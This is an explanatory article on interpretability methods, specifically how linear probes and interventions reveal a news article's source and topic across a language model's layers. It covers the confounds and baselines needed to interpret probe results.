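# How language models represent a text's source and its content across layers

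## What do source, content and layer mean here?

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The model converts the text into long lists of numbers and recomputes them in a sequence of steps, called layers, before it outputs a prediction. Researchers can record the numbers at every layer and test what information they carry. For a news article, that information may include the source (where the article comes from) and the content (its topic, its claims and the evidence it gives). Researchers try to find out at which layers each can be read from the numbers, and to what extent the model represents them separately.

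Source and content can vary independently. If the same article about a new bridge appears under the masthead of Reuters and then under that of the *National Enquirer*, only the source changes. Two Reuters articles, one on the bridge and one on a vaccine trial, share a source but differ in content. Liao and Cao (2026) varied both in *Brand-as-Memory*. They rendered six neutral articles on mundane subjects as screenshots under each of eight outlets, from the *New York Times* to the *Enquirer*, and gave them to vision-language models, which take images as well as text.

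In ordinary news collections, source and content are correlated. A sports daily prints sport and a financial daily prints markets, so knowing the outlet helps predict the topic. Still, each has its own effect on the wording. *FrenchNews-7* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts articles from several French publishers by editorial desk. It relied most on topical words, such as "football" and "match" for sport or "président" and "gouvernement" for politics. In a sample of 199 articles, only four tokens identified the publisher, and masking them changed no score. *Inverting Foundation Models of Brain Function with Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) instead holds the content fixed, comparing headlines on stories that the Associated Press, the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian* and Reuters all covered. The estimated scores were more formal for the AP and more negative for the *Financial Times*.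 The comparison is only an illustration, because it used five headlines per outlet and had no ground truth.

### Stated, unstated and implied

A source can be an outlet, an author or a type of publication. It is stated if the input names it, in a masthead, byline or web address, and unstated if a reader has to infer it from wording and style. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) uses a broad unstated source: whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) use a narrower one, the individual author of an article. All 13 authors write for the *Guardian*, so the outlet is constant.

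A researcher who puts a text's full web address in front of it states some of the text's content as well as its source. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues point out that in an address such as en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Metadata, the domain usually corresponds to the page's format and quality, while the part after it usually corresponds to the topic.

A source's identity is also distinct from the credibility and political slant that readers associate with it. A model may have learned the same associations, but a measurement of credibility alone does not identify the outlet, since two equally trusted newspapers would give the same result. A model might also identify a small local paper correctly without having learned anything about its reputation.

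Some papers use "knowledge source" for a different question, whether an answer comes from the prompt or from training. Examples are *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (Tighidet, Mei and colleagues, 2024) and *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Boer, Brink and Ulmer, 2026). Journalists also use "source" for the people an article quotes, and *Don't quote me on that* (2021) uses the word in that sense.

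### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model looks up a starting vector for each token, and every layer then does two things to it. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The vector for "bat", for instance, may start out with features of both the animal and the sport, and may lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. A feed-forward network then processes each position by itself. Leaving aside some rescaling, the layer adds both results to the vector that it received:

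h(next layer) = h(this layer) + attention output + feed-forward output

This running vector is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. Gemma 3 4B, the small Google model used in *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers per activation. Each token therefore yields 35 vectors, counting the starting vector.

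Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so information that enters at layer 5 can still be there at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it. If researchers can read the source at layer 20, they still don't know which layer added it.

The other feature is that attention in standard text-generating models runs only backwards, so a position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. A masthead at the top of a page is available to every token after it. Evidence for an unstated source has to build up as the text goes on, and at the tenth token of an article there is very little earlier text to show its style. Laubrock notes that if a question follows the article, information about the article can reach the answer only through the positions after the text.

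### Reading activations with a probe

The standard instrument is the linear probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations while the model itself stays fixed. It computes

logits = Wh + b

where h is the activation, W is a table of weights with one row per class, b is a list of offsets, and the logits are one score per class. A further step turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. For eight outlets and activations of 2,560 numbers, W has 20,480 entries. The researcher adjusts W and b on labelled articles and then measures how often the probe names the right outlet for articles that it has not seen.

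Keller and Eisenmann trace the method to neuroscience, where researchers train similar classifiers on brain scans. Each unit of a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas researchers can read every number in a language model exactly. They deliberately keep the probe linear so that it can only weight and add these numbers. Its success therefore suggests that the information is already in the activation in a simple form, though a probe can also succeed for the wrong reasons. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues instead trained classifiers with three layers of their own, which can pick up more complicated patterns. Their results show that the information can be recovered, but not that it is encoded linearly.

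An article has hundreds of tokens, and the researcher must decide which activation h to use. One choice is the last token, which can draw on the whole text. Its activation also has to serve the next prediction, however, and this may crowd out other things. The alternative is an average over all T tokens at a layer, as in *SV-Detect* (2026), which looks for signs of AI-generated text:

a = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

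Averaging activations over a text suits properties that are spread thinly across it, such as style, better than it suits a stated source. If a masthead takes up three tokens of a 600-token article, its activations make up half a per cent of the average, and the outlet will be visible only to the extent that attention has carried information about it to the other tokens. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues compromise by using a single token but cutting each article off at the hundredth, so their probe works from an opening passage rather than the whole article.

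A layer profile is a plot of probe scores by layer, with a separate probe trained on each layer. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) gives examples from diffusion language models, which produce text by refining a whole passage in several rounds. In one of these models, Dream, a probe for sentiment was already right 88.5% of the time at layer 0 and levelled off above 97% in later layers, while a probe for topic peaked at layer 23 of 28. In another, LLaDA, the topic probe peaked at layer 28 of 32. To compare models of different sizes, researchers divide the layer number by the total number of layers to get relative depth, which is about 0.82 for the topic peak in Dream and 0.88 in LLaDA. The peak alone can mislead, because most of the sentiment information in Dream was already present at layer 0 and later layers raised accuracy by about nine points.

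A probe that blends all layers can do better than one that uses only the last. In their work on prompt versus training, Boer and colleagues found that blending raised the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, by 7 to 11 points.

### Changing and decomposing activations

A probe shows that information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers intervene.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run, the donor. Liao and Cao do this with two screenshots of the same article under different mastheads, and express the result at each layer as (patched output − original output) / (donor output − original output). A value of 0 means the swap at that layer doesn't change the output, and a value of 1 means it produces the full difference in output between the two mastheads.

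Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction v to the activation h, giving h + αv, and the researcher observes how the output changes as α grows. The direction is often the difference between the average activations of two classes. In Laubrock's study, it runs from the average activation for human text to the average for AI text.

Sparse autoencoders address the problem that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as a trusted news outlet, and researchers can use it to steer the model.

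### Why a next-word predictor gains from tracking both

Nobody trains a language model to recognise Reuters. Training rewards it for giving a high probability to whichever token comes next, and the source turns out to help with that. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) treats a document as the product of two steps: chance first picks a hidden context, and then the words given that context. If the hidden context is a source s, the ideal prediction is a weighted average over all possible sources:

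p(next | text) = Σₛ p(s | text) · p(next | s, text)

The first factor is the probability of each source given the text so far, and the second is what that source would write next. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) uses the same decomposition, with an artificial grammar in place of the outlet.

Suppose that outlets A and B are equally likely at first. The article then contains two phrases, each three times as likely in A as in B, and the phrases are independent once the outlet is given. The odds in favour of A become 1 × 3 × 3, or 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90%. Now suppose that A would write "Mr" next 60% of the time and B 10% of the time. Without the two phrases, the best forecast for "Mr" is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 35%. With them, it is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 55%. The training penalty is the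 negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, so if "Mr" comes next, the penalty drops from 1.05 to 0.60. If the phrases are not independent, for example because both come from one press release, the second adds little evidence and the odds stay closer to 3 to 1.

The same formula holds for topic, with a topic t in place of s, and a complete version sums over pairs of source and topic. Eight outlets and six topics make 48 pairs, whose probabilities take 47 independent numbers to write down. Separate lists for source and topic need only 7 + 5 = 12. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found that transformers (the type of network behind current language models) tend to learn the separate form, which needs fewer numbers, when trained on artificial data with several hidden factors. The networks put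 the factors in perpendicular parts of the residual stream. This reduces accuracy somewhat if the factors are not conditionally independent, but even then the networks tended to use it early in training. Real outlets and topics are hardly independent, as the sports daily shows, so it is unclear how well the result applies to them.

Experiments that state the source outright give some idea of the size of the gain. Higuchi and colleagues generated text from 32 artificial grammars and put grammar labels in front of part of the training data. The prediction error fell substantially when the label was present at test time, but when it was absent, training with labels made no difference to the average error. On real web text, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found that putting a web address in front of each document lowered the training error of a model with 1.5 billion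 parameters, whereas labels for topic and format did not. This doesn't establish that source matters more than topic, because *Beyond URLs* attributes the faster fall in error to copying: an address often contains words that are about to appear in the text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) prevents such copying by replacing the addresses with random strings. The resulting models performed as well as those trained with readable addresses, so it seems enough to mark which documents belong together.

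All of this suggests why a model might track the source, but it does not prove that a model does. The weighted average is an identity of probability theory, so it holds for any predictor, however it computes its probabilities. A network could learn directly that certain phrases make "Mr" more likely, without computing any intermediate quantity that represents the outlet. A model can also be used to identify a text's source without any single activation having to contain the answer. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) trained a model on texts that begin with a code for their origin, such as Wikipedia or Reviews. Running a new text once under each code and comparing the probabilities shows which origin fits best, but that comparison takes place outside the network.

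Whether networks compute the intermediate quantity is therefore an empirical question, and the evidence from artificial settings is fairly encouraging. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) derives a link between learned representations and the probabilities of hidden concepts, under idealised assumptions including sufficient data and effective optimisation. Higuchi and colleagues could read the hidden grammar from their models with linear probes once the text was long enough. After only five tokens, models trained with detailed labels were near chance, while models that had always had to infer the grammar from the text did better. This is what one would expect if models learn to infer the grammar because they need it to predict the text.

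*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends this to off-the-shelf language models, which read sequences from 40 artificial processes with hidden states. Linear probes recovered the probabilities of the hidden states better than the controls did, wherever theory allowed a difference. In one process, Mess3, theory allows no difference because those probabilities are linearly equivalent to the forecast of the next token, so a linear probe cannot distinguish the two. The same could happen with two news agencies if the model distinguishes them only by the words they are likely to use next.

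## When does a successful probe show that a model represents the source or the topic?

Suppose a probe identifies the right outlet for 95% of unseen articles at layer 20. The model may have inferred the outlet from the writing style, but the probe could reach the same score if the outlet's name were still in the text, if each outlet had its own favourite topics, or if many test articles were copies of training articles. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, makes this point about probes meant to detect whether a model saw certain test questions during training. Such a probe will use any difference between the two sets of texts, whether or not it is related to training. Outlet and topic probes have the same weakness, so each alternative explanation needs a separate check.

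### Leaked names and boilerplate

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection of "real" and "fake" news on which text classifiers routinely reach F1 scores above 0.98. The real articles all came from Reuters, and the fake ones came from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. The word "Reuters" appeared in 99.21% of the real articles, typically in the opening dateline, and in 0.04% of the fake ones. A classifier could therefore classify nearly every article correctly by looking for that one word. A classifier that saw only the articles' section labels scored 1.000, because no section label occurred in both classes.

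The usual check is to mask the text by deleting outlet and author names, web addresses and standard phrases. Verma removed datelines, all other mentions of Reuters, and duplicate articles. A simple word-count classifier's score fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814, and it was still 0.926 without the thousand most predictive single words. The remaining evidence was house style, with "said" and the names of weekdays indicating Reuters, and "video" and "featured image" indicating the websites.

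Whether house style is a confound depends on what the probe is supposed to measure. It confounds a probe of truthfulness, but a probe for an unstated source should pick it up. If the claim is about a stated source, the name can stay in the text, but then a high score shows little more than that the activations retain a word from the input, and a perfect score at every layer would not be surprising. Photo credits and invitations to subscribe are a borderline case, since they identify the outlet but hardly count as writing style. Reporting the score both with and without them is the most informative option.

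### When the outlet predicts the topic

Suppose two outlets publish the same number of articles, all on politics or sport. Outlet A devotes 80% of its articles to politics and outlet B devotes 20%. A classifier given only the topic is most accurate if it answers "A" for politics and "B" for sport. It then labels 80% of each outlet's articles correctly, without any information about how either outlet writes. On balanced data, with 50 political and 50 sports articles from each outlet, its accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing. The confound also affects topic probes. A topic probe that uses only the outlet would score 80% on the skewed data and 50% on the balanced data.

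A probe's accuracy can fall to 50% even when the activations contain information about the source. Suppose that, besides the topic, they contain a stylistic cue that points to the right outlet 75% of the time, whatever the topic. On the skewed data, the topic gives odds of 4 to 1 and the style gives odds of 3 to 1. When the two point to different outlets, the topic is the stronger evidence, so the best possible probe trained on this data always follows the topic. It scores 80% on skewed data and 50% on balanced data, the same as a probe with no access to style. A new probe trained on balanced data would score 75%. Researchers therefore need to balance the training data as well as the test data.

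A crossed design goes further than balancing by pairing the same content with every source. Liao and Cao's screenshots have this design, so the article does not predict the masthead. A crossed design is only possible when the source is stated. For unstated sources, the closest substitute is several outlets' coverage of the same event, although the outlets may still select different facts.

Balancing by broad topic can also leave other differences between collections. In *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, Faye, Icard and colleagues (2026) compared articles from propaganda sites and mainstream newspapers. They selected the mainstream articles by date and by keywords about the war in Ukraine, and the two collections covered broadly similar topics. But the share of straight reporting, as opposed to opinion or satire, was more than six times as high in the mainstream collection. RoBERTa, a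 language model they trained further for this task, told the collections apart with 99.7% accuracy, and a method based on word frequencies reached 98.5%. The researchers considered these scores suspicious.

### Holding out whole outlets, topics or datasets

The standard test of a probe divides the articles at random into a training set and a test set, so both sets contain articles from the same outlets, often about the same events. *We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of 34,737 articles from 73 outlets, in which only 3.11% of articles had a different political label from their outlet. A classifier could therefore be right about 97% of the time by recognising the outlet and giving its usual leaning, regardless of what the article argued.

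Baly and colleagues removed the names of outlets and authors and built two training sets for the same 1,200 test articles, which came from 12 outlets. Only one of the training sets could include other articles from those outlets. Because the test articles are identical, a difference in score mostly reflects whether the classifier was trained on articles from those outlets.

An outlet probe can't be tested on outlets missing from its training data, because it has no labels for them. The researcher can hold out topics instead, for example by training on politics and sport and testing on health. For a topic probe, it makes sense to hold out outlets. A probe for the type of publication, such as news agency or tabloid, can be tested on both held-out topics and held-out outlets.

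When Verma trained on some subject areas and tested on others, the best linear text classifier's F1 fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067. Much of this fall occurred because fake articles made up 46.1% of the ordinary test set but only 11.9% of the new one. With the proportions matched, F1 was 0.9427. That is still a real loss, although the subject labels partly coincided with different publications, so the test changed topic and source together. A split by date would not have revealed this loss, since training on older articles and testing on newer ones made almost no difference, presumably because house style changed little over the period.

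Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the effect for linear probes that used language-model activations to distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones. The data were about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Ordinary cross-validation splits the prompts into five parts and tests on each in turn, so training includes prompts from every dataset. Fomin compared this with leaving out one whole dataset at a time and testing on it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one) was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 with held-out datasets. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. The gap for news could well be larger or smaller, but outlets in a news collection correspond to the datasets here.

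Random splits can also put copies of the same text in both the training and test sets. In Verma's collection, 1,739 of 8,978 test articles, or 19.4%, occurred word for word in the training set. This is especially common in news because many papers print the same agency story under their own headlines. Such copies inflate a topic probe's score. They can lower an outlet probe's score because the same text then has several labels, but successive versions of a story on one website make the outlet easier to guess. Removing duplicates before splitting and keeping all versions of a story in the same set addresses these problems.

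### Memorised labels and control tasks

A probe is a trained classifier, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels, which it kept wherever it appeared, so "run" might always get label 17. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word from its activation and memorising its label.

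They call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe got 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, which requires memorising arbitrary labels. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so the extra capacity helped almost entirely with memorisation. Hewitt and Liang made such probes more selective by shrinking the hidden layer to ten units, but dropout, the most popular way of constraining them, didn't reliably help.

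Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. These are the results for linear probes on ELMo's two layers, and on an untrained network that received ELMo's initial word vectors:

| Activations from | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

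The probe is more accurate on layer 1 but more selective on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify in layer 1, which gives the probe a shortcut. A layer profile for outlets could have the same problem, because an early peak might mean only that the outlet's characteristic words are easiest to identify there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this design because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task. The ideal way to solve the control task is therefore to memorise each word's label, which makes the control a poor match for the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This number is lower when the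 property is easier to extract.

Recent work often uses the term "control task" more loosely. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses it for any task with random labels for the inputs. If the inputs are whole articles and each has its own random label, nothing a probe memorises will help with new articles, and even a very powerful probe will score at chance. The random label has to belong to something that recurs, such as a topic. A researcher could, for example, randomly assign each of 100 narrow topics to one of two fictitious outlets. The probe's accuracy on new articles about these topics would then show how well it can do by recognising topics and memorising which outlet each one was assigned to.

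*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) provides a useful example of how to control for a confound, in this case position. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the chain, so a probe could predict success from position alone. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled-label control, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

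The same method works for outlets if the researcher shuffles the outlet labels within each topic. In the 80/20 example, 80% of political articles would still carry the label "A", so a control probe could reach 80% accuracy from the topic alone. Any accuracy above that from the original probe must come from something other than the politics/sport distinction.

### More dimensions than examples

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained linear probes to distinguish 24 questions that are politically sensitive in China from 24 similar questions that are not. The probes were 100% accurate at every layer tested in all nine models. But in Qwen3-8B, probes for food versus technology, science versus history and geography versus music were also perfect at every layer tested. This shows that a perfect score is unremarkable, but not that the political probe was wrong, since these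 topics do differ. Shuffled labels cast more doubt on the political result, because from layer 3 onwards a probe could reproduce even a random division of the 48 questions without error.

Each activation in this model has 4,096 numbers, so the probe has 4,096 weights with which to satisfy 48 conditions. Unless some of the activations are redundant, some set of weights will fit any labels, even shuffled ones. Frank had measured accuracy on the same questions that the probe had trained on. With cross-validation, accuracy on shuffled labels fell to about 50%, while accuracy on the true labels was between 73% and 100% across eight models.

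Frank also held out one whole political subject at a time, such as Tibet or Xinjiang. Accuracy at the best layer ranged from 91.7% to 100%, which is decent evidence that the probes detected something more general than individual subjects, though each held-out group had only two to eight questions. For some models, accuracy also depended on the choice of layer. GLM-4 averaged only 78.8% across the middle and later layers.

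Choosing the best layer after seeing the results can create an apparent effect. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model will answer a medical question correctly. With shuffled labels, their AUC averaged 0.488 over all layers, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, but the best layer in one condition reached 0.622. The real labels gave 0.71 to 0.77. A fair comparison uses the best layer from the shuffled runs as well. Another precaution is to reduce the number of dimensions before training. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), which had 784 examples and 2,048 numbers per activation, the probes used only the 16 directions along which the activations varied most.

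When a probe uses several activations from each text, a control that shuffles the labels has to keep each text's labels together. *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of small networks on artificial sequences, shuffled the labels of whole sequences rather than individual positions. For news, the labels should be shuffled by article, because shuffling them by position would break up the pattern of labels within each article, which the real probe can use.

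Shuffling the labels cannot detect a confound. It breaks the link between label and topic along with every other link, so a probe that uses only the topic will pass. Verma's collection also passed, with an AUC of 0.497 on shuffled labels, even though the real labels coincided with the source.

### What the words alone give away

A probe that predicts an article's outlet may score well merely because the activations preserve the article's words. To measure how well the words alone predict the outlet, researchers train a classifier on the text itself. The standard input is TF-IDF features, which count words and short phrases and give less weight to those that occur in many documents.

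*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports a full set of such baselines for a probe that distinguishes ten emotions. Guessing would give 10.0%, and shuffled labels gave 10.6%. TF-IDF reached 54.6%, a probe on the initial word vectors reached 54.5%, and a probe on the best layer reached 63.6%. The model's layers therefore accounted for only about nine of the best probe's roughly 54 points above chance.

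The best baseline depends on the property. For house style, counts of short character strings are useful because they can capture spelling and word endings. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses strings of three to five characters. For topic, a sentence embedding is a stronger baseline because it condenses a text's meaning into one vector. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests probes for the capabilities that a request calls for, using 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probes were right 79.09% of the time, compared with about 62% for both phrase counts and sentence embeddings. A similar test on news might use *Guardian* articles that mention Reuters repeatedly.

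A probe can beat text classifiers on average without beating them on every category. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes for different steps of reasoning did better than the text classifiers overall, but the classifiers were slightly better at recognising where a model breaks a problem into parts, because those passages use stock phrases. For a fair comparison, the text classifier also needs as many training examples as the probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxic language had an AUC of 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled texts and 0.836 with 500.

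*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the best text baseline. This is a sensible rule for concluding that a model represents something, but a probe that fails to beat the baseline doesn't show that the representation is absent. If an outlet's vocabulary identifies it almost every time, word counts will score close to 100%, and a probe can hardly do better even if the model explicitly represents the outlet.

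### A model with random weights

Another baseline keeps the model's architecture but replaces its learned weights with random ones. This network has learned nothing about outlets or topics, but different words still produce different activations, and a probe can learn from those differences.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a neuroscience demonstration in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social scenes in the brain of a dead fish. It compares probes on trained models with probes on 100 randomised versions of the same model. If k of the B random versions score at least as well as the trained model, the p-value is

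p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 random versions of the model, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. In BERT, a language model from 2018, sentiment probes did better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random versions at any layer. For parts of speech, the test could distinguish them only at the middle layers.

A further test on Pythia-160m, a small text-generating model, kept the initial word vectors intact and randomized only the later layers. A probe trained on the word vectors explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates of named places. This fell to about 38% after the random layers and rose slightly after the trained layers. Most of the location information was therefore already in the word vectors. This version of the baseline suits layer profiles because it isolates what the layers add.

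Even a careful baseline may vary across layers. Braun found that baseline profiles in Pythia models varied by up to 29.1 percentage points between layers when the two sets of texts came from different periods. The profiles tended to vary more when the surface difference between the sets was larger, with a correlation of 0.87 over six comparisons. A peak in an outlet's layer profile could therefore come from differences in wording that are easiest to detect at that layer. Subtracting the baseline helps but adds uncertainty. In Braun's study, one result's p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once the calculation allowed for noise in the baseline.

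### Available to the model or used by it?

If an outlet probe scores well above the text classifiers and the random networks when the names are masked, the topics are balanced, and the test articles cover new topics, the researcher can say that the information is linearly available at that layer. This means that a weighted sum of the layer's numbers separates the outlets, and the result isn't due to any of the shortcuts tested. A failed probe supports a weaker conclusion, because the information may be present in a non-linear form or at another token.

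A successful linear probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Later layers may not use the weighted sum that the probe computes, or that sum may be a by-product of predicting vocabulary that does not affect the model's assessment of an article. In an example from Frank, four models were asked in Chinese about Tiananmen. One produced propaganda, another gave a factual answer, a third made things up and a fourth avoided the question, although probes could read political sensitivity from the activations of all four. Frank accordingly ranks evidence from probes in four levels: separating the training examples, generalising to held-out groups, changing the model's behaviour by intervening on the activations, and explaining the cases where the intervention goes wrong. Without an intervention, even a well-controlled probe reaches only the second level.

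## At which layers can topic and genre be read?

A few words, such as "goalkeeper", "penalty" and "midfield", are often enough to identify an article's topic. A layer profile for topic is therefore hard to interpret without a profile for the words themselves.

### How long the words stay readable

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes on 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, to identify a word's dictionary form (such as "walk" for "walked") from the word's activation. In English, linear probes were right 80% to 100% of the time in the earliest layers and less often in deeper ones. Accuracy fell most in BERT and similar models, which process text in both directions, and least in text-generating models with more than five billion parameters. The drop also varied by language. For Turkish, average accuracy fell from 95% to 25%, while for Russian and Chinese it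 was still between 60% and 80% in the later layers.

The words can probably still be read this far into the model because the residual stream carries them forward. When Li and Subramani probed only the output of the attention heads, accuracy in the middle layers was roughly 20% to 40%, compared with 60% to 90% for the residual stream.

The probes did barely better on dictionary forms than on a control task with random labels, so Li and Subramani conclude that surface correlations account for most of the accuracy in the early layers. A topic probe, however, may work from recognisable words alone.

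Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found a less regular curve. Their probe had to identify the exact token by mapping each activation back to the vector that the model had first looked up for that token. They tested versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, along with two embedding models, which are trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle, then partly recovered before dropping again near the end. The recovery means that the information was still somewhere in the middle layers' activations, in a form that the probe could not read.

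Shared words can also give texts similar representations when their meanings differ. Rizwan and colleagues compared sentences such as "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes" with a paraphrase and with a near-copy in which the boxes were closed. The near-copy's representation was often closer to the original's than the paraphrase's was. These errors were rarer in later layers but did not disappear, even in the embedding models.

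At the bottom of the network, the link between words and topic is exact if the researcher averages over tokens. At layer 0, before any attention, a token's activation is just its starting vector e (leaving aside any information about position). If token w occurs n_w times in an article of T tokens, the average activation is

a = Σ_w (n_w / T) e_w

and a linear probe, apart from its offsets, computes

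Wa = Σ_w (n_w / T) (W e_w)

Here W e_w is a fixed list of scores for token w, one per topic. The probe weights these scores by how often each token occurs and adds them up, as a word-count classifier does. The learned vectors can still help with words that were missing from the probe's training articles, because related words tend to have similar vectors and therefore similar scores. But strong probe performance on topic at layer 0 doesn't show what the model does with an article.

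In higher layers, a decline in how accurately a probe identifies individual words need not hurt a topic probe much. If a probe can identify 60% of the words in a 600-word football report, it still gets about 360 right, and far fewer would be enough to identify the topic.

### Topic mixtures as a target

Few articles have only one topic. A piece about public money for a new stadium might be 60% sport, 30% politics and 10% economics, and researchers can train a probe to predict these proportions instead of a single label. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) did this for several language models in *Deep de Finetti*.

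They obtained the proportions from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical model of how documents are generated. In LDA, a topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary, so a geology topic gives high probability to words like "mineral" and "sedimentary". LDA assumes that each document has a mixture of topics, θ, and that each word is produced by drawing a topic at random from θ and then drawing a word from that topic. Researchers fit the model to a collection by estimating the topics and each document's mixture from the words that tend to occur together, so no one has to label the documents.

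The mixture then takes the place of the label. The probe turns an activation into K proportions g₁ to g_K that sum to one, and training minimises the cross-entropy

loss = −Σₖ θₖ log gₖ

averaged over documents. For the stadium article, a probe that outputs exactly 60%, 30% and 10% has a loss of 0.90. A probe that outputs 90%, 5% and 5% has a loss of 1.26, although it also names the right main topic. Zhang and colleagues report both how often the main topic was right and how far the whole mixture was off.

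They expect mixtures in a language model because of a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. If word order doesn't matter, the ideal next-word prediction is a weighted average over possible mixtures, just as it can be a weighted average over possible sources. Word order does matter in real text, but less for topic than for grammar.

Zhang and colleagues first trained small networks on artificial documents, each made of 100 words drawn at random from five topics. A probe on the next-word predictor identified the main topic 82.8% of the time when documents concentrated on few topics, and 70.5% of the time when the mixtures were more even. Word vectors trained directly for the task, without a language model, did better, at 85.8% and 79.4%. The probe might therefore have learned most of the relationship between words and topics itself, using the network only to tell words apart.

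To check this, they trained five networks on data from five different sets of topics and probed each network on all five datasets. The probes did well only when the network had been trained on the same topics as the dataset. If the networks had only given each word a distinctive vector, the probes should have done well on every dataset with any of the networks, so the networks must have learned something about their topics. This pattern was weaker in a small version of BERT.

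The natural-text experiments used existing language models and two collections, 20 Newsgroups (informal online posts) and WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles). The table shows how often the probe identified a text's main topic out of 20 LDA topics, where guessing would give 5%.

| Model | 20 Newsgroups | WikiText-103 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 with random weights | 27.3% | 58.1% |
| BERT | 56.3% | 84.9% |
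| GPT-2 | 61.4% | 86.7% |
| GPT-2 Large | 62.4% | 88.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.6% | 87.3% |

Training clearly helps, but model size makes little difference. Llama 2 is only about one point better than GPT-2, despite having more than 50 times as many parameters. The WikiText-103 scores come from only 60 test documents, so I would put no weight on the small differences in that column.

I would also read the high scores cautiously, because LDA estimates its mixtures from word counts alone, so a probe needs only the vocabulary to predict them. This probably explains how a network with random weights could reach 58.1%. A text classifier would have shown how much of the remaining gap could be closed using the words alone, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one for these two collections.

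The scores in the table come from the last layer, so topic is still readable there. Zhang and colleagues also searched the other layers and found that earlier and later ones encoded the mixtures equally well, though they give no scores by layer. Similar performance across layers is plausible here because they averaged over all tokens and their target depends only on the words.

Some evidence suggests that topic matters for prediction. Over about 700,000 tokens from 20 Newsgroups, GPT-2 predicted text slightly better at positions where the probe identified the topic correctly, after controlling for position and differences between documents. Clearly written passages could also explain this, by making the text easier to predict and the topic easier to identify.

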